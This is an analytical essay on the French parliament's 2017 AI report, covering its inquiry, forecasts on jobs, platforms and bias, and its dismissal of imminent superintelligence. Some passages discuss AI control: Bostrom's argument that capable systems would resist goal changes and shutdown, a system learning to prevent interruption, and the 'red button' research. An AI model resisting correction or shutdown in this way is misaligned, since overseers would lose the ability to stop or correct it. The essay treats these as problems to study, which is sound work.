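# The French parliament's 2017 report on artificial intelligence, "Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée"

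## How the report came about

In March 2017, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology adopted *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, a report of about 275 pages on artificial intelligence (AI) by two of its members, the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot. De Ganay and Gillot (2017) judged AI to be above all beneficial, with real risks that people can identify, anticipate and control. They dismissed as a fantasy the idea that a machine would soon surpass humans in all intellectual abilities, known as superintelligence, and considered the threat uncertain even in the long term.

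### The Office and its rapporteurs

Parliament created the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST, or "the Office") by a law of 8 July 1983. Its job is to anticipate complex scientific and technical questions that legislators may have to settle, and to explain them in time. In early 2017 its members were 17 deputies from the National Assembly and 18 senators, with a deputy, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, as president and a senator, Bruno Sido, as first vice-president.

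The Office takes up a subject only when another parliamentary body, typically a standing committee, refers it. It then names rapporteurs, the members who conduct the inquiry and write the report. Its rules require them to begin with a feasibility study, which sets out what is already known, what they could usefully find out in the time allowed and what resources they would need. They may then propose dropping the subject, changing the question or going ahead.

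The Office chose two rapporteurs for the AI report, one from each chamber and each side of politics. The leaflet they issued with the report lists de Ganay as deputy for the Loiret and a member of Les Républicains, the main centre-right party, and Gillot as senator for the Val-d'Oise in the Socialist group. Gillot is sometimes wrongly described as a deputy. She also chaired the national council for scientific, technical and industrial culture, which advises on public understanding of science. That background probably explains partly why so much of the report is devoted to explanation. Both rapporteurs considered spreading scientific knowledge a civic duty.

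### The setting, 2015 to 2017

The Senate's economic affairs committee requested the report on 29 February 2016. On 15 March, the program AlphaGo completed a 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014, had built it by combining techniques that included learning from rewards and a search method based on random sampling. Some people had thought such a win impossible because Go seemed to require a subtlety only humans have. De Ganay and Gillot took the result as confirmation that the committee had asked a good question.

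Public argument about AI began with an open letter in January 2015 on the technology's potential dangers, and official bodies joined in during 2016. The White House published three reports between October and December, the British House of Commons produced one, and Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, presented a draft on civil-law rules for robots. De Ganay and Gillot included in their volume of annexes a summary of the first White House report, which concluded that general regulation of AI research was impracticable for the moment and that existing rules were enough. The two French rapporteurs ended up close to that position.

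The French government did not launch its own initiative, France IA, until January 2017. It promised a national plan for March, by which time the parliamentary inquiry was practically finished. Official work on AI was also not widely known. De Ganay told his colleagues that the people he and Gillot had met in Brussels did not know about the White House and Commons reports.

### The vocabulary

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1956 summer school at Dartmouth College organised by the computer scientists John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. De Ganay and Gillot treat it as a label for many different technologies. In their account, ordinary computing handles problems with a known algorithm, a finite and unambiguous series of instructions leading to a result, while AI takes on problems that don't yet have a satisfactory one. What counts as AI therefore keeps changing, because people stop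 regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it reliably.

Most of the progress that had caught parliament's attention came from machine learning. Programmers supply a large set of examples and a model whose parameters can be adjusted, because there are too many possible situations to write a rule for each. In supervised learning, the usual form in 2017, each example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph labelled "car". The program compares its answer with the right one, changes its parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process.

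Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks of many layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the products, and puts the sum *x* through a simple function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The results go on to the next layer. During training, backpropagation carries the error at the output back through the layers and corrects the weights. Researchers had worked out most of this by the 1980s, and plentiful data and faster processors made it practical in the 2010s. The rapporteurs disliked the biological language. They pointed out that these networks contain no synthetic neurons and that the metaphor adds to the confusion that the term "artificial intelligence" had already created.

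Four further terms describe how capable such machines might become. In the report, weak AI means systems that perform particular tasks without general understanding, which covers every AI system in use in 2017, including AlphaGo. Strong AI would be a machine with general intelligence comparable to a human's, and discussions of it often assume that the machine would also be conscious. A superintelligence would outdo people at every kind of intellectual work. De Ganay and Gillot use "singularity" for the passage from weak to strong AI. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described the idea in 1965 without naming it, and the writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the name, focused instead on a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. The passage to strong AI and the runaway process could in principle each happen without the other, so an argument against one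 is not necessarily an argument against the other.

### Six months, and what they left out

The Office named its rapporteurs on 18 May 2016, and they presented their feasibility study on 28 June. For the study, they reviewed the Office's reports back to the mid-1990s, on subjects such as digital health, big data in farming, drones over nuclear sites, and robots and the law. None had dealt with AI directly and as a whole. They found no public report from outside parliament that took stock of the technology and its opportunities and risks. The only works they found that came close were Delvaux's draft and a 2012 proposal for a green paper on the law of robotics.

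Hearings started in September 2016 and had to stop at the end of February 2017, when parliament broke off for the presidential and legislative elections, with Senate elections to follow. This left de Ganay and Gillot a little over six months, which they called very short for such an important subject. They described the result as exploratory work that others should continue.

The rapporteurs therefore limited themselves to five of nine possible fields of inquiry: public research, private research, philosophical and ethical questions, political and legal questions, and education. They treated economics, industry and finance as secondary because these were further from the Office's scientific speciality. They thought medicine deserved its own report, and it appears here mostly as an illustration. The report covers transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, only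 in part, because the rapporteurs regarded it as more an ideological project than a scientific reality.

De Ganay and Gillot excluded defence altogether, because military AI was largely a matter for international regulation and because secrecy would have made information extremely hard to get. Both reasons are fair, but the exclusion meant that an inquiry intended to calm the debate passed over one of the things people were most worried about. In July 2015 more than a thousand public figures had called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and the report mentions that appeal among the events that had stirred up the public.

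The rapporteurs made ethics the common theme of the inquiry because it touched nearly every field they had kept. They also thought this focus would spare them the temptation to draft binding law, which they believed would freeze the rules and slow innovation. When the inquiry ended, they were still unconvinced that legislation was urgent. That may well have been right in 2017, but the inquiry's design already reflected a preference against legislating.

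### The witnesses

De Ganay and Gillot worked by interview, travel and reading. They questioned researchers, entrepreneurs, lawyers and officials in Paris, attended a week-long seminar on AI ethics at Arcachon, and made four trips abroad:

| Destination | Dates | Among the people and institutions on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 21–22 September 2016 | Human Brain Project and Blue Brain Project |
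| United Kingdom | 13–16 December 2016 | Royal Society, Alan Turing Institute, Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford), Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (Cambridge) |
| United States | 22–29 January 2017 | DARPA, MIT, Future of Life Institute, Google, Apple, Facebook, OpenAI, Stuart Russell at Berkeley |
| Brussels | 8–9 February 2017 | European Commission, Mady Delvaux, Université libre de Bruxelles |

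The rapporteurs consulted several organisations that worried about advanced AI, including the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2015 open letter. At Oxford they met Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. In San Francisco they spoke to Jack Clark and Catherine Olsson of OpenAI, then a young foundation with the stated aim of promoting ethical and open AI. They also visited DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, although they had excluded military uses from their study.

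De Ganay and Gillot heard their French advisers more often, however. They spent one day at Oxford and one at Cambridge, but their list of people met names the computer scientists Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Laurence Devillers four times each: for the feasibility study, in the Paris interviews, at Arcachon and at the public hearing. Raja Chatila, a roboticist, and Max Dauchet, who chaired a national commission on research ethics in computing, appear three times each. All four are presented in the report as sceptical of strong AI or of talk of machines "beating" humans, and the additional contact with them probably influenced it.

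The list also mixes people whom the rapporteurs questioned at length with conference speakers, such as the minister of defence, who took part in a one-day event at the National Assembly in February 2017. According to a footnote, the rapporteurs met Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Oxford institute and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and according to the chapter on deep learning, they met Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, several times. Neither name is on the list, so either the list is incomplete or the text slightly overstates the rapporteurs' contact with them.

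Some of the French researchers who had gone to work for large American technology companies or their Chinese equivalents refused to meet the rapporteurs. The rapporteurs did not visit China or Japan, and for China they relied in part on information from the French embassy's science service.

The main public event was a day of hearings at the Senate on 19 January 2017. De Ganay and Gillot divided it into five round tables, on the technologies, research strategy, political and economic questions, ethics, and law, with 29 speakers in total. Axelle Lemaire, the junior minister for digital affairs, also spoke. Google and Facebook each sent a public-affairs representative. None of the British or American institutes concerned with long-term risk took part, and neither did the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), which wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research. The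 rapporteurs interviewed AFCIA privately in November, and the record runs to about eleven pages, the longest of any interview in the annexes. The annexes contain no comparable record of the conversations in Oxford, Boston or San Francisco, so readers have only the report's quotations for what Armstrong or Russell said.

About 97,000 people watched the hearing live on Facebook, which the rapporteurs said was a record for the Senate. The recording on the Senate's website had fewer than 2,000 views by the end of the month.

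### The vote and the title

The Office met on 14 March 2017. Members objected to some of the proposals but adopted the report unanimously, subject to drafting corrections. The rapporteurs filed it with both chambers the next day. They went on editing after the vote. De Ganay had told the meeting that they would add to the report once the government had released the details of its AI plan, and the published text cites a DeepMind paper from April.

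The report has three parts. In the first, de Ganay and Gillot explain their method, recount the history of AI, including the two "winters" in the 1970s and 1990s when it lost funding, and survey research in France and abroad. The second part covers the economic, social, ethical, legal and scientific issues, and includes the pages on the singularity. The third contains fifteen proposals, which the rapporteurs grouped under the three adjectives of the title.

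*Maîtrisée* means that the technologies should be as safe, transparent and fair as possible. The official English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence* (De Ganay and Gillot, 2017), translates it as "controlled", though the French word also suggests mastery of a skill or a subject. *Utile*, useful, means that AI should respect humanist values and benefit everyone, after a broad public debate. *Démystifiée* refers to the public's picture of AI, and reflects the report's view that people are reluctant to accept the technology largely because of unfounded catastrophic visions. De Ganay assured the Office that he and Gillot had approached the subject without preconceptions. Yet they also said that one purpose of their work was to reassure the public, which is an awkward aim for an inquiry that had to decide whether the public was right to be afraid.

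## What the report expected of AI, and the risks it took to be real

De Ganay and Gillot expected AI to transform the economy and daily life, though they would not say how soon. Most of their forecasts came from the people they had interviewed, so they give a good idea of what specialists in Paris and California believed in early 2017.

### A spring after two winters

The rapporteurs called the period a "spring" of AI and drew a warning from the field's history. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1970 Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an ordinary person in three to eight years. A computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AI has proved important new theorems only in the 2020s.

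Funders lost patience in the 1970s, because the programs worked only on simple cases and nobody knew how to give a machine common sense. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which imitate a specialist's reasoning with rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". These systems worked well in narrow fields, such as diagnosing blood infections, but became hard to manage as the rules multiplied, and the second winter followed.

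The two earlier AI winters made caution reasonable, but a third has not come. The report already contained part of the explanation. Expert systems became harder to run as they grew, whereas deep learning, the rapporteurs noted, performs better the more data it has. The cost of storing a gigabyte had also fallen, from about $10 million in the 1950s to four cents in 2015. The rapporteurs did not ask whether a method that improves with scale might escape the cycle of enthusiasm and winter.

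The report identified one large scientific obstacle. Machine learning still depended mostly on examples that people had labelled, whereas a child soon learns to tell a lion from a cat without thousands of corrections. In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in February 2016, Yann LeCun said that machines would not be truly intelligent until researchers had solved unsupervised learning, which means learning without labels. He thought this might take many years or several decades, but said that nobody really knew.

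Language models got around the obstacle by taking the answers from the data itself. A model reads a passage of text and gives a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over billions of pages that nobody has had to label. To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning.

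Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, in June 2017, three months after the Office's vote. OpenAI trained its first GPT model this way in 2018. Developers still use labelled examples at a later stage, when they tune a model with answers that people have written or rated, but there are far fewer of these than pages of text.

LeCun had suggested that the solution might be predictive learning, and he was right about that, though it came sooner than he had allowed for. He does not consider the problem solved, because he doubts that text alone can teach a machine how the physical world works. The rapporteurs were more doubtful than LeCun. They wrote that success was not at all certain and that spending on it should stay in proportion, a view that has held up worse than their other technical judgements.

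### Cars, chatbots and proteins

The rapporteurs' list of sectors that use AI covers banking and farming, among others, but not computer programming, now one of the main uses of AI. The rapporteurs briefly mention protein folding, the subject of a research project in Grenoble. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structure of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement, and two of its makers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

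De Ganay and Gillot gave a range of 5 to 30 years for driverless cars, after which driving would probably be a hobby for nostalgic enthusiasts. They expected public reluctance, especially in France, to delay the cars more than engineering problems would. Engineering has proved a bigger obstacle than they thought. Tesla had announced 500,000 autonomous cars by 2020 and did not deliver them. Waymo, Google's sister company, had tested its cars over 3.5 million kilometres by the time of the report, but needed years more before it could run driverless taxis in several American cities.

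The rapporteurs were more perceptive about chatbots, which in 2017 followed scripted questions and answers and did not remember a conversation. They said chatbots would need a memory and some grasp of emotion, and language models now have a good deal of both. They also relayed the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron's warning that a machine that displays feelings deceives its users and can encourage them to become too attached. Two managers at SoftBank Robotics added that a programmer who knew a little psychology could play on people's emotions, even if only to get them to take their medicine.

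### Platforms

The economic chapter begins with the power of a few very large companies. De Ganay and Gillot argued that AI favours a market in which the winner takes all, or at least most. A company with many users collects more data, trains better algorithms on it and attracts more users. It can then buy its rivals. Large companies bought 140 AI start-ups between 2011 and 2016. The rapporteurs feared monopolies that stood above nations, with power that had no known historical precedent.

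The report listed nine American companies as leaders in the field, including Google, Facebook, IBM, Twitter and Salesforce, and said Chinese companies might catch up. China had led the world in publications on deep learning for three years. Baidu, China's main search engine, had described 100,000 images with 95.42% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for Google.

The report's main forecast was right, as American and Chinese companies dominate AI in 2026. But several of the leaders are not on the rapporteurs' lists. OpenAI was then a small foundation, which they had visited in San Francisco, and Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist. The rapporteurs probably missed these companies because they based their forecast on access to user data. Much of the text that trains language models came from the public web, where any well-funded laboratory could collect it, and computing power became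 the scarcer resource. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had plenty of computing power, and they supplied and invested in the newcomers.

### Jobs

The rapporteurs heard sharply conflicting forecasts about work, and the studies they cited counted different things. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced the best-known estimate. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn produced a much lower one for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The consultancies McKinsey and Roland Berger also had their own estimates, as did the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi (COE), France's advisory council on employment.

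| Study | Where | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | United States | 47% of jobs at risk |
| McKinsey, 2014 | Not specified | 60% of occupations could have 30% of their activities automated |
| Roland Berger, 2014 | France | 42% of occupations highly automatable; 3 million jobs could go by 2025 |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | OECD countries | 9% of jobs threatened |
| COE, January 2017 | France | Under 10% of jobs threatened; half likely to change significantly |

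The gap between 47% and 9% comes mainly from the unit of analysis. Frey and Osborne worked with whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations, counting everyone in an occupation that scored above 70% as at risk. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey in which individual workers described what they did. Two bookkeepers may do quite different work, and many people in a "high-risk" occupation also persuade, advise or solve problems face to face. Few jobs consisted almost entirely of tasks that a machine could take over, and the result for the United States was also about 9%. Both studies estimated what was technically possible, not how many people would lose their jobs.

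De Ganay and Gillot preferred the COE's study, which also looked at tasks and drew on a French survey of working conditions. They complained that the alarming reports counted the jobs machines would destroy but ignored the ones they would create, which are harder to see in advance. A new process lets a firm produce more with less labour, but it can also lower prices and raise demand, and a new product can open a new market. The COE had reviewed 16 studies of earlier waves of technology and found that these indirect gains had more than made up for the direct losses.

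This is a respectable argument, though it assumes that the future will resemble the past. The rapporteurs admitted that economic theory did not settle the question and that personal convictions prevailed. They believed that innovation would eventually increase the total number of jobs and make work more interesting, and that cooperation between people and machines "should be happy". Their one serious reservation was that technology might spread faster than workers could retrain.

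Roland Berger's deadline has now passed. About 69% of French people aged 15 to 64 were in work in 2025, compared with about 64% in 2014, so the economy more than replaced any jobs that digital technology destroyed. Studies that try to isolate the effect of AI disagree. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford examined American payroll records in 2025. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours. The Danish data stop in 2024 and the American data in mid-2025, so they show little about how AI agents, which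 carry out long tasks by themselves, may affect work.

The American result does cast doubt on a common assumption of 2017, that skilled workers would fare better than others. The COE expected technology to go on favouring them, and the White House report that de Ganay and Gillot summarised in their annexes suggested that low-paid occupations would suffer most. But language models are good at the written and analytical work that graduates do in their first jobs. Cédric Sauviat, the president of AFCIA, had told the rapporteurs that experts such as doctors and lawyers were also under threat, and the rapporteurs themselves observed that AI was already affecting statisticians, financial analysts and radiologists. Sauviat's view of whose work AI would affect has so far proved more accurate than that of the official studies.

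### France's position

De Ganay and Gillot thought France underestimated itself. It had an excellent school of mathematics and, by the government's provisional count, 5,300 researchers in 230 public teams working on AI. Facebook had chosen Paris over London for a research laboratory in 2015. The rapporteurs counted 240 specialised start-ups. That figure is not a reliable count of French companies, because their examples include a British firm, a Russian one and Intuitive Surgical, a Californian maker of surgical robots.

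France had trouble keeping its AI graduates and companies. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat told the rapporteurs that almost all the students from the specialised master's courses at the École normale supérieure left France as soon as they graduated. Between January 2014 and October 2016, about 30 French AI start-ups raised $108 million, while eight British ones raised $900 million. The rapporteurs warned that France might fall behind, and wanted young companies to be able to grow without a large foreign firm buying them as soon as they looked viable. In 2019 the American loudspeaker company Sonos bought Snips, a start-up that the report had described on a page of its own.

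France's strengths in AI were real, however. In 2023 three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris, and it has become Europe's best-known developer of large language models. Two of them came from Facebook's Paris laboratory, which had seemed to be draining French talent but also trained some of it. As of 2026, few countries have a developer of their own like Mistral, though its models are behind the best American and Chinese ones.

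### Biased data, black boxes and filter bubbles

The rapporteurs devoted only about five pages to the risks they considered real. On bias, they explained that a learning algorithm reproduces whatever discrimination is in its data, often invisibly, and that the fault lies more in the data than in the algorithm. This is true in many cases, but designers can also introduce bias through what they choose to have a program predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, even though the cost records were accurate.

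De Ganay and Gillot described the opacity of deep learning as an entirely unsolved problem. They did not distinguish the question of why training such networks works so well in general, for which there was no satisfactory theory, from the question of why a particular network gives a particular answer, which is what a patient or a judge would want to know. The rapporteurs called for basic research and supported TransAlgo, a platform for testing algorithms that the computing institute Inria was setting up. Researchers can now trace some of a model's internal steps, but they still cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers.

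The concern about filter bubbles came from the American activist Eli Pariser, who argued that personalised feeds enclose people in what they already believe. The rapporteurs said that the authorities must combat any such enclosure, whether political, ideological or intellectual. Later evidence for the effect is weaker than they assumed. During the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced what some 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months, and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of the old feed. The rapporteurs were also too hopeful about the fact-checking that Facebook was introducing as a remedy. Its parent company ended that programme in the United States in 2025.

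### Losing control without an enemy

The remaining risks concern safety. Someone might hack a drone or a driverless car. The rapporteurs noted that Waymo guarded against this by connecting its cars to the internet only when necessary. They also considered systems that go wrong without being attacked.

The report gave the example of a study that Thierry Berthier, a specialist in cyberdefence, had begun in 2016 with Ganascia and the strategist Olivier Kempf. They were working out a concrete scenario in which AI systems drift into a military crisis. They assumed that the AI did not wish to do harm and did not understand its surroundings or its own activity, and they used only capabilities that existed or were under development, notably in DARPA's programmes. In their account, human choices and automatic mechanisms that may each be harmless alone can combine in a chain that produces a critical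 situation.

De Ganay and Gillot gave the study one paragraph and did not retell its scenario. Something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 a large automated sale of futures set off rapid trading among other programs, and American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes before mostly recovering. None of the programs was designed to cause a crash. The rapporteurs mentioned elsewhere that algorithms placed 90% of financial orders, but did not connect this to the scenario. In a military version, one program might classify a radar signal, another might rank it as a threat and a third might move forces in response, while the other side's systems reacted to the movement. Testing each program separately would not reveal the problem, and people might have too little time to step in.

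Oddly, the report's most concrete account of lost control comes from defence, which the rapporteurs had excluded. Armies have since moved towards such systems. *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (De Roucy Rochegonde, 2026) describes Russian tests of combat robots in Ukraine and a French project, Pendragon, that is due to start equipping the army in the summer of 2027.

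The rapporteurs took the problem of controlling AI seriously. They noted that Google had raised the possibility of a system learning to prevent people from interrupting it, and they called for more research. Adapting a phrase of the philosopher Raymond Aron about the Cold War, they wrote that since peace with the machines was improbable, the task was to make war impossible. This is a startling sentence in a report that set out to reassure. A few pages later, they dismissed the idea that superintelligence was imminent. The two positions are compatible, because a system can escape control without general intelligence or hostile intentions. But the rapporteurs did not consider whether the control problem would grow as machines became more capable.

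## The report's case against imminent superintelligence

After discussing bias, black boxes and filter bubbles, De Ganay and Gillot turned to superintelligence and concluded that the idea that it was imminent was "pure fantasy". Some of their arguments are about forecasting and others are about the nature of machines, and some have held up better than others.

### The rapporteurs' argument

The rapporteurs thought it unreasonable to deny that strong AI was possible, but just as unreasonable to announce that it was near, because nobody could demonstrate such a claim scientifically. Earlier predictions had failed. They quoted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who noted in 2004 that Alan Turing had expected an intelligent computer by the end of the twentieth century. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also considered the date of strong AI impossible to predict.

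Recent successes were also narrower than they looked. AlphaGo was perhaps the best Go player of all time, but it could not talk or tell a cat from a dog, as any human beginner at Go can. Laurence Devillers added that AlphaGo's match compared one man with a machine that had a hundred engineers behind it. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan noted that a supermarket calculator outdoes the clever people who once did sums by hand, but he did not think this made it intelligent. On this view, AI is a growing collection of techniques for particular problems, and adding more of them does not amount to creating a general mind.

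The philosopher John Searle raised a deeper objection with his Chinese room thought experiment. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a catalogue of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person matches the shapes of the characters against the rules to produce sensible answers. To the people outside, the room seems to contain a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer likewise handles symbols by their form alone, so it can simulate understanding without having any, even if it passes Turing's test by conversing like a human. The rapporteurs found this persuasive. They added that calculation could not capture all of human intelligence, which includes emotions and the intelligence of the body.

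The rapporteurs instead expected augmented intelligence. Greg Corrado, a research director at Google, told them this was a more accurate name than artificial intelligence. François Taddéi, who ran an interdisciplinary research centre in Paris, gave the example of chess, where a human and a machine together could beat either one alone. The rapporteurs went further and wrote that such "centaurs" were always stronger than any machine.

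The report's last argument was that alarm does harm. It raised the possibility that the big American technology companies and Elon Musk were supporting so many ethics initiatives to clear themselves of blame, or to distract from immediate problems such as the use of data and privacy. It left the question undecided and gave the initiatives the benefit of the doubt, but objected that they devoted too much attention to the idea that a strong AI might wipe out humanity. It criticized transhumanism more harshly, comparing it to a religion and calling its hope of ending death and suffering a denial of human nature.

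### The people they were answering

The report gives the opposing side little space. It mentions I. J. Good in a footnote, refers to Nick Bostrom's book only by title, and gives Stuart Armstrong one sentence.

In 1965, Good asked his readers to suppose that a machine could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind, and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. The rapporteurs' quotation stops there. It omits the part of the passage about danger, which is Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

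In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any aim, even a trivial one. He also argued that almost any aim would give the machine reasons to keep itself running, protect its goal from changes and acquire resources, even if it hated no one, because these would help it succeed.

Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve. Once the machine does most of the improving itself, *O* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, because the easy discoveries come first, growth is only linear. Whether Good's explosion happens therefore depends on *R*, which nobody could measure in 2017. Bostrom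 also did not claim that superintelligence was near. He wrote in his preface that his argument did not assume an approaching breakthrough or a predictable date, so the rapporteurs' best point does not refute it.

Armstrong told the rapporteurs that strong AI might come sooner than expected. The report includes his remark but not his reasons, some of which he had published. In 2012 he and Kaj Sotala studied past predictions of human-level AI and found that experts did no better than amateurs. More than a third of the forecasters had predicted it would arrive in roughly 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they wrote. Armstrong agreed with the rapporteurs that such predictions are unreliable, but he concluded that human-level AI could arrive earlier than predicted as well as later.

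AFCIA wanted to ban research aimed at superhuman AI, which it called illegitimate and dangerous, and saw a ban as the only way to avoid disaster. The rapporteurs found Sauviat's case well constructed but excessive, or even unfounded. Jacques Attali, an economist who had advised President Mitterrand, called in late 2016 for a moratorium on AI technologies, which surprised de Ganay. By contrast, Bostrom and Armstrong wanted more research, on how to keep advanced systems safe. De Ganay and Gillot listed the ban, the moratorium and the 2015 open letter close together as examples of alarm, and a reader could easily take them for one campaign.

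The rapporteurs also mischaracterized Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google. They called him the main promoter of the idea of this existential risk, but he is an optimist who expects people to merge with their machines and live far longer. A few pages later, they themselves present him as the chief prophet of transhumanism, which they describe as a utopia.

The report also gets Kurzweil's dates wrong. According to its main text, he predicted that machines would rival human intelligence by 2020 and surpass it in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected affordable computers to match the brain's raw processing capacity by about 2020, as a footnote in the report correctly notes, but he predicted human-level intelligence for 2029. He predicted the singularity for 2045, when he thought machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than that of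 all the people alive in 2005. His date for human-level AI is therefore still three years away.

### The letter of January 2015

De Ganay and Gillot said that no serious argument supported the open letter's warning that AI might turn malicious. In their English summary, they added that the warning had no scientific basis.

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), begins with the steady progress of AI and its huge potential benefits, and recommends research on how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". This is hardly a warning, and the rapporteurs quote the sentence elsewhere in their report. Gillot told the Office that ignorant people were spreading the catastrophist visions of AI, but the letter's signatories were not ignorant of the field. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice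 from the Cambridge centre that the rapporteurs visited, lists among the first signatories all three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and the president of AAAI, the field's main scientific association.

The letter came with a longer paper, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), drafted by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Most of it gives examples of useful research on subjects such as the economic effects of automation, liability for driverless cars and mathematical proof that a program does what its designers intended. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, noted that the paper also raised legal and ethical questions about such weapons.

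The paper does argue that a system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including an operator who wants to switch it off or give it another task. Russell and his co-authors presented this as a problem to study and mentioned that an earlier panel of AI researchers had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, who had signed the letter, worked on a way to design systems that would not learn to resist interruption. This was the "red button" research that the rapporteurs credited to Google and took seriously.

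The report's charge is therefore fair only in the narrow sense that the letter gives no argument that machines will become malicious, a claim it never makes. The rapporteurs did not answer the attached paper's serious argument that a machine could resist control without malice.

### Distraction and motive

The suspicion of a smokescreen had some basis, since part of the money came from the industry. Stop Killer Robots reported that Musk gave $10 million for research grants four days after the letter came out. But someone with a stake in the matter can still be right, and some people who warn of extinction have given up jobs to do so. Geoffrey Hinton, whom de Ganay named in 2017 among the leading academics Google had hired, left the company in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

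In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings crowd out other concerns. They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. These results count against the rapporteurs' fear that the public would lose sight of the real problems. The experiments measured public opinion, so they cannot show how companies or legislators divide their time.

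### What an unknown date allows

The rapporteurs said that nobody could show when strong AI would arrive. This supported their view that confident predictions of its imminent arrival had no basis. But they also called imminent arrival itself a fantasy, which is a claim about timing that, by their own reasoning, nobody could support.

The rapporteurs wrote in one heading that the singularity may be a long-term risk, and in the conclusion that the reality of the long-term threat is "not certain". Gillot told the Office that machines were still very far from human intelligence and might never reach it. The rapporteurs also called strong AI itself a fantasy, two pages after stating that denying its possibility makes no sense. They never said how many years they meant by the short and medium term.

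"Not certain" could mean a probability of 5% or 95%, and a legislator would want to know roughly which. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed AI researchers a few years earlier, the median answers were a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. These were guesses, open to Armstrong's criticism of all such forecasts, but they show that a person can doubt that such machines are imminent and still think them likely enough to prepare for. No superintelligence has appeared in the nine years since the report, so the rapporteurs were right about the short term.

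### Danger without understanding

Searle accepts that a program might behave exactly as if it understood, and denies only that it would understand. Some philosophers reply that the person in his room is only one component and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that the person could memorise all the rules and still not understand a word. This dispute matters a great deal for deciding whether machines have minds, but it has little bearing on whether they are safe, because a room that explained how to break into a bank's computers would be just as dangerous whether or not it understood its answers.

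The rapporteurs could have seen this from the military scenario they cited, which involved AI that understood nothing. They also quoted the sociologist Dominique Cardon, who thought that believers in strong AI were projecting human ways of reasoning onto machines. His criticism applies equally to the rapporteurs, who would take the danger seriously only if machines had consciousness, emotion and a body.

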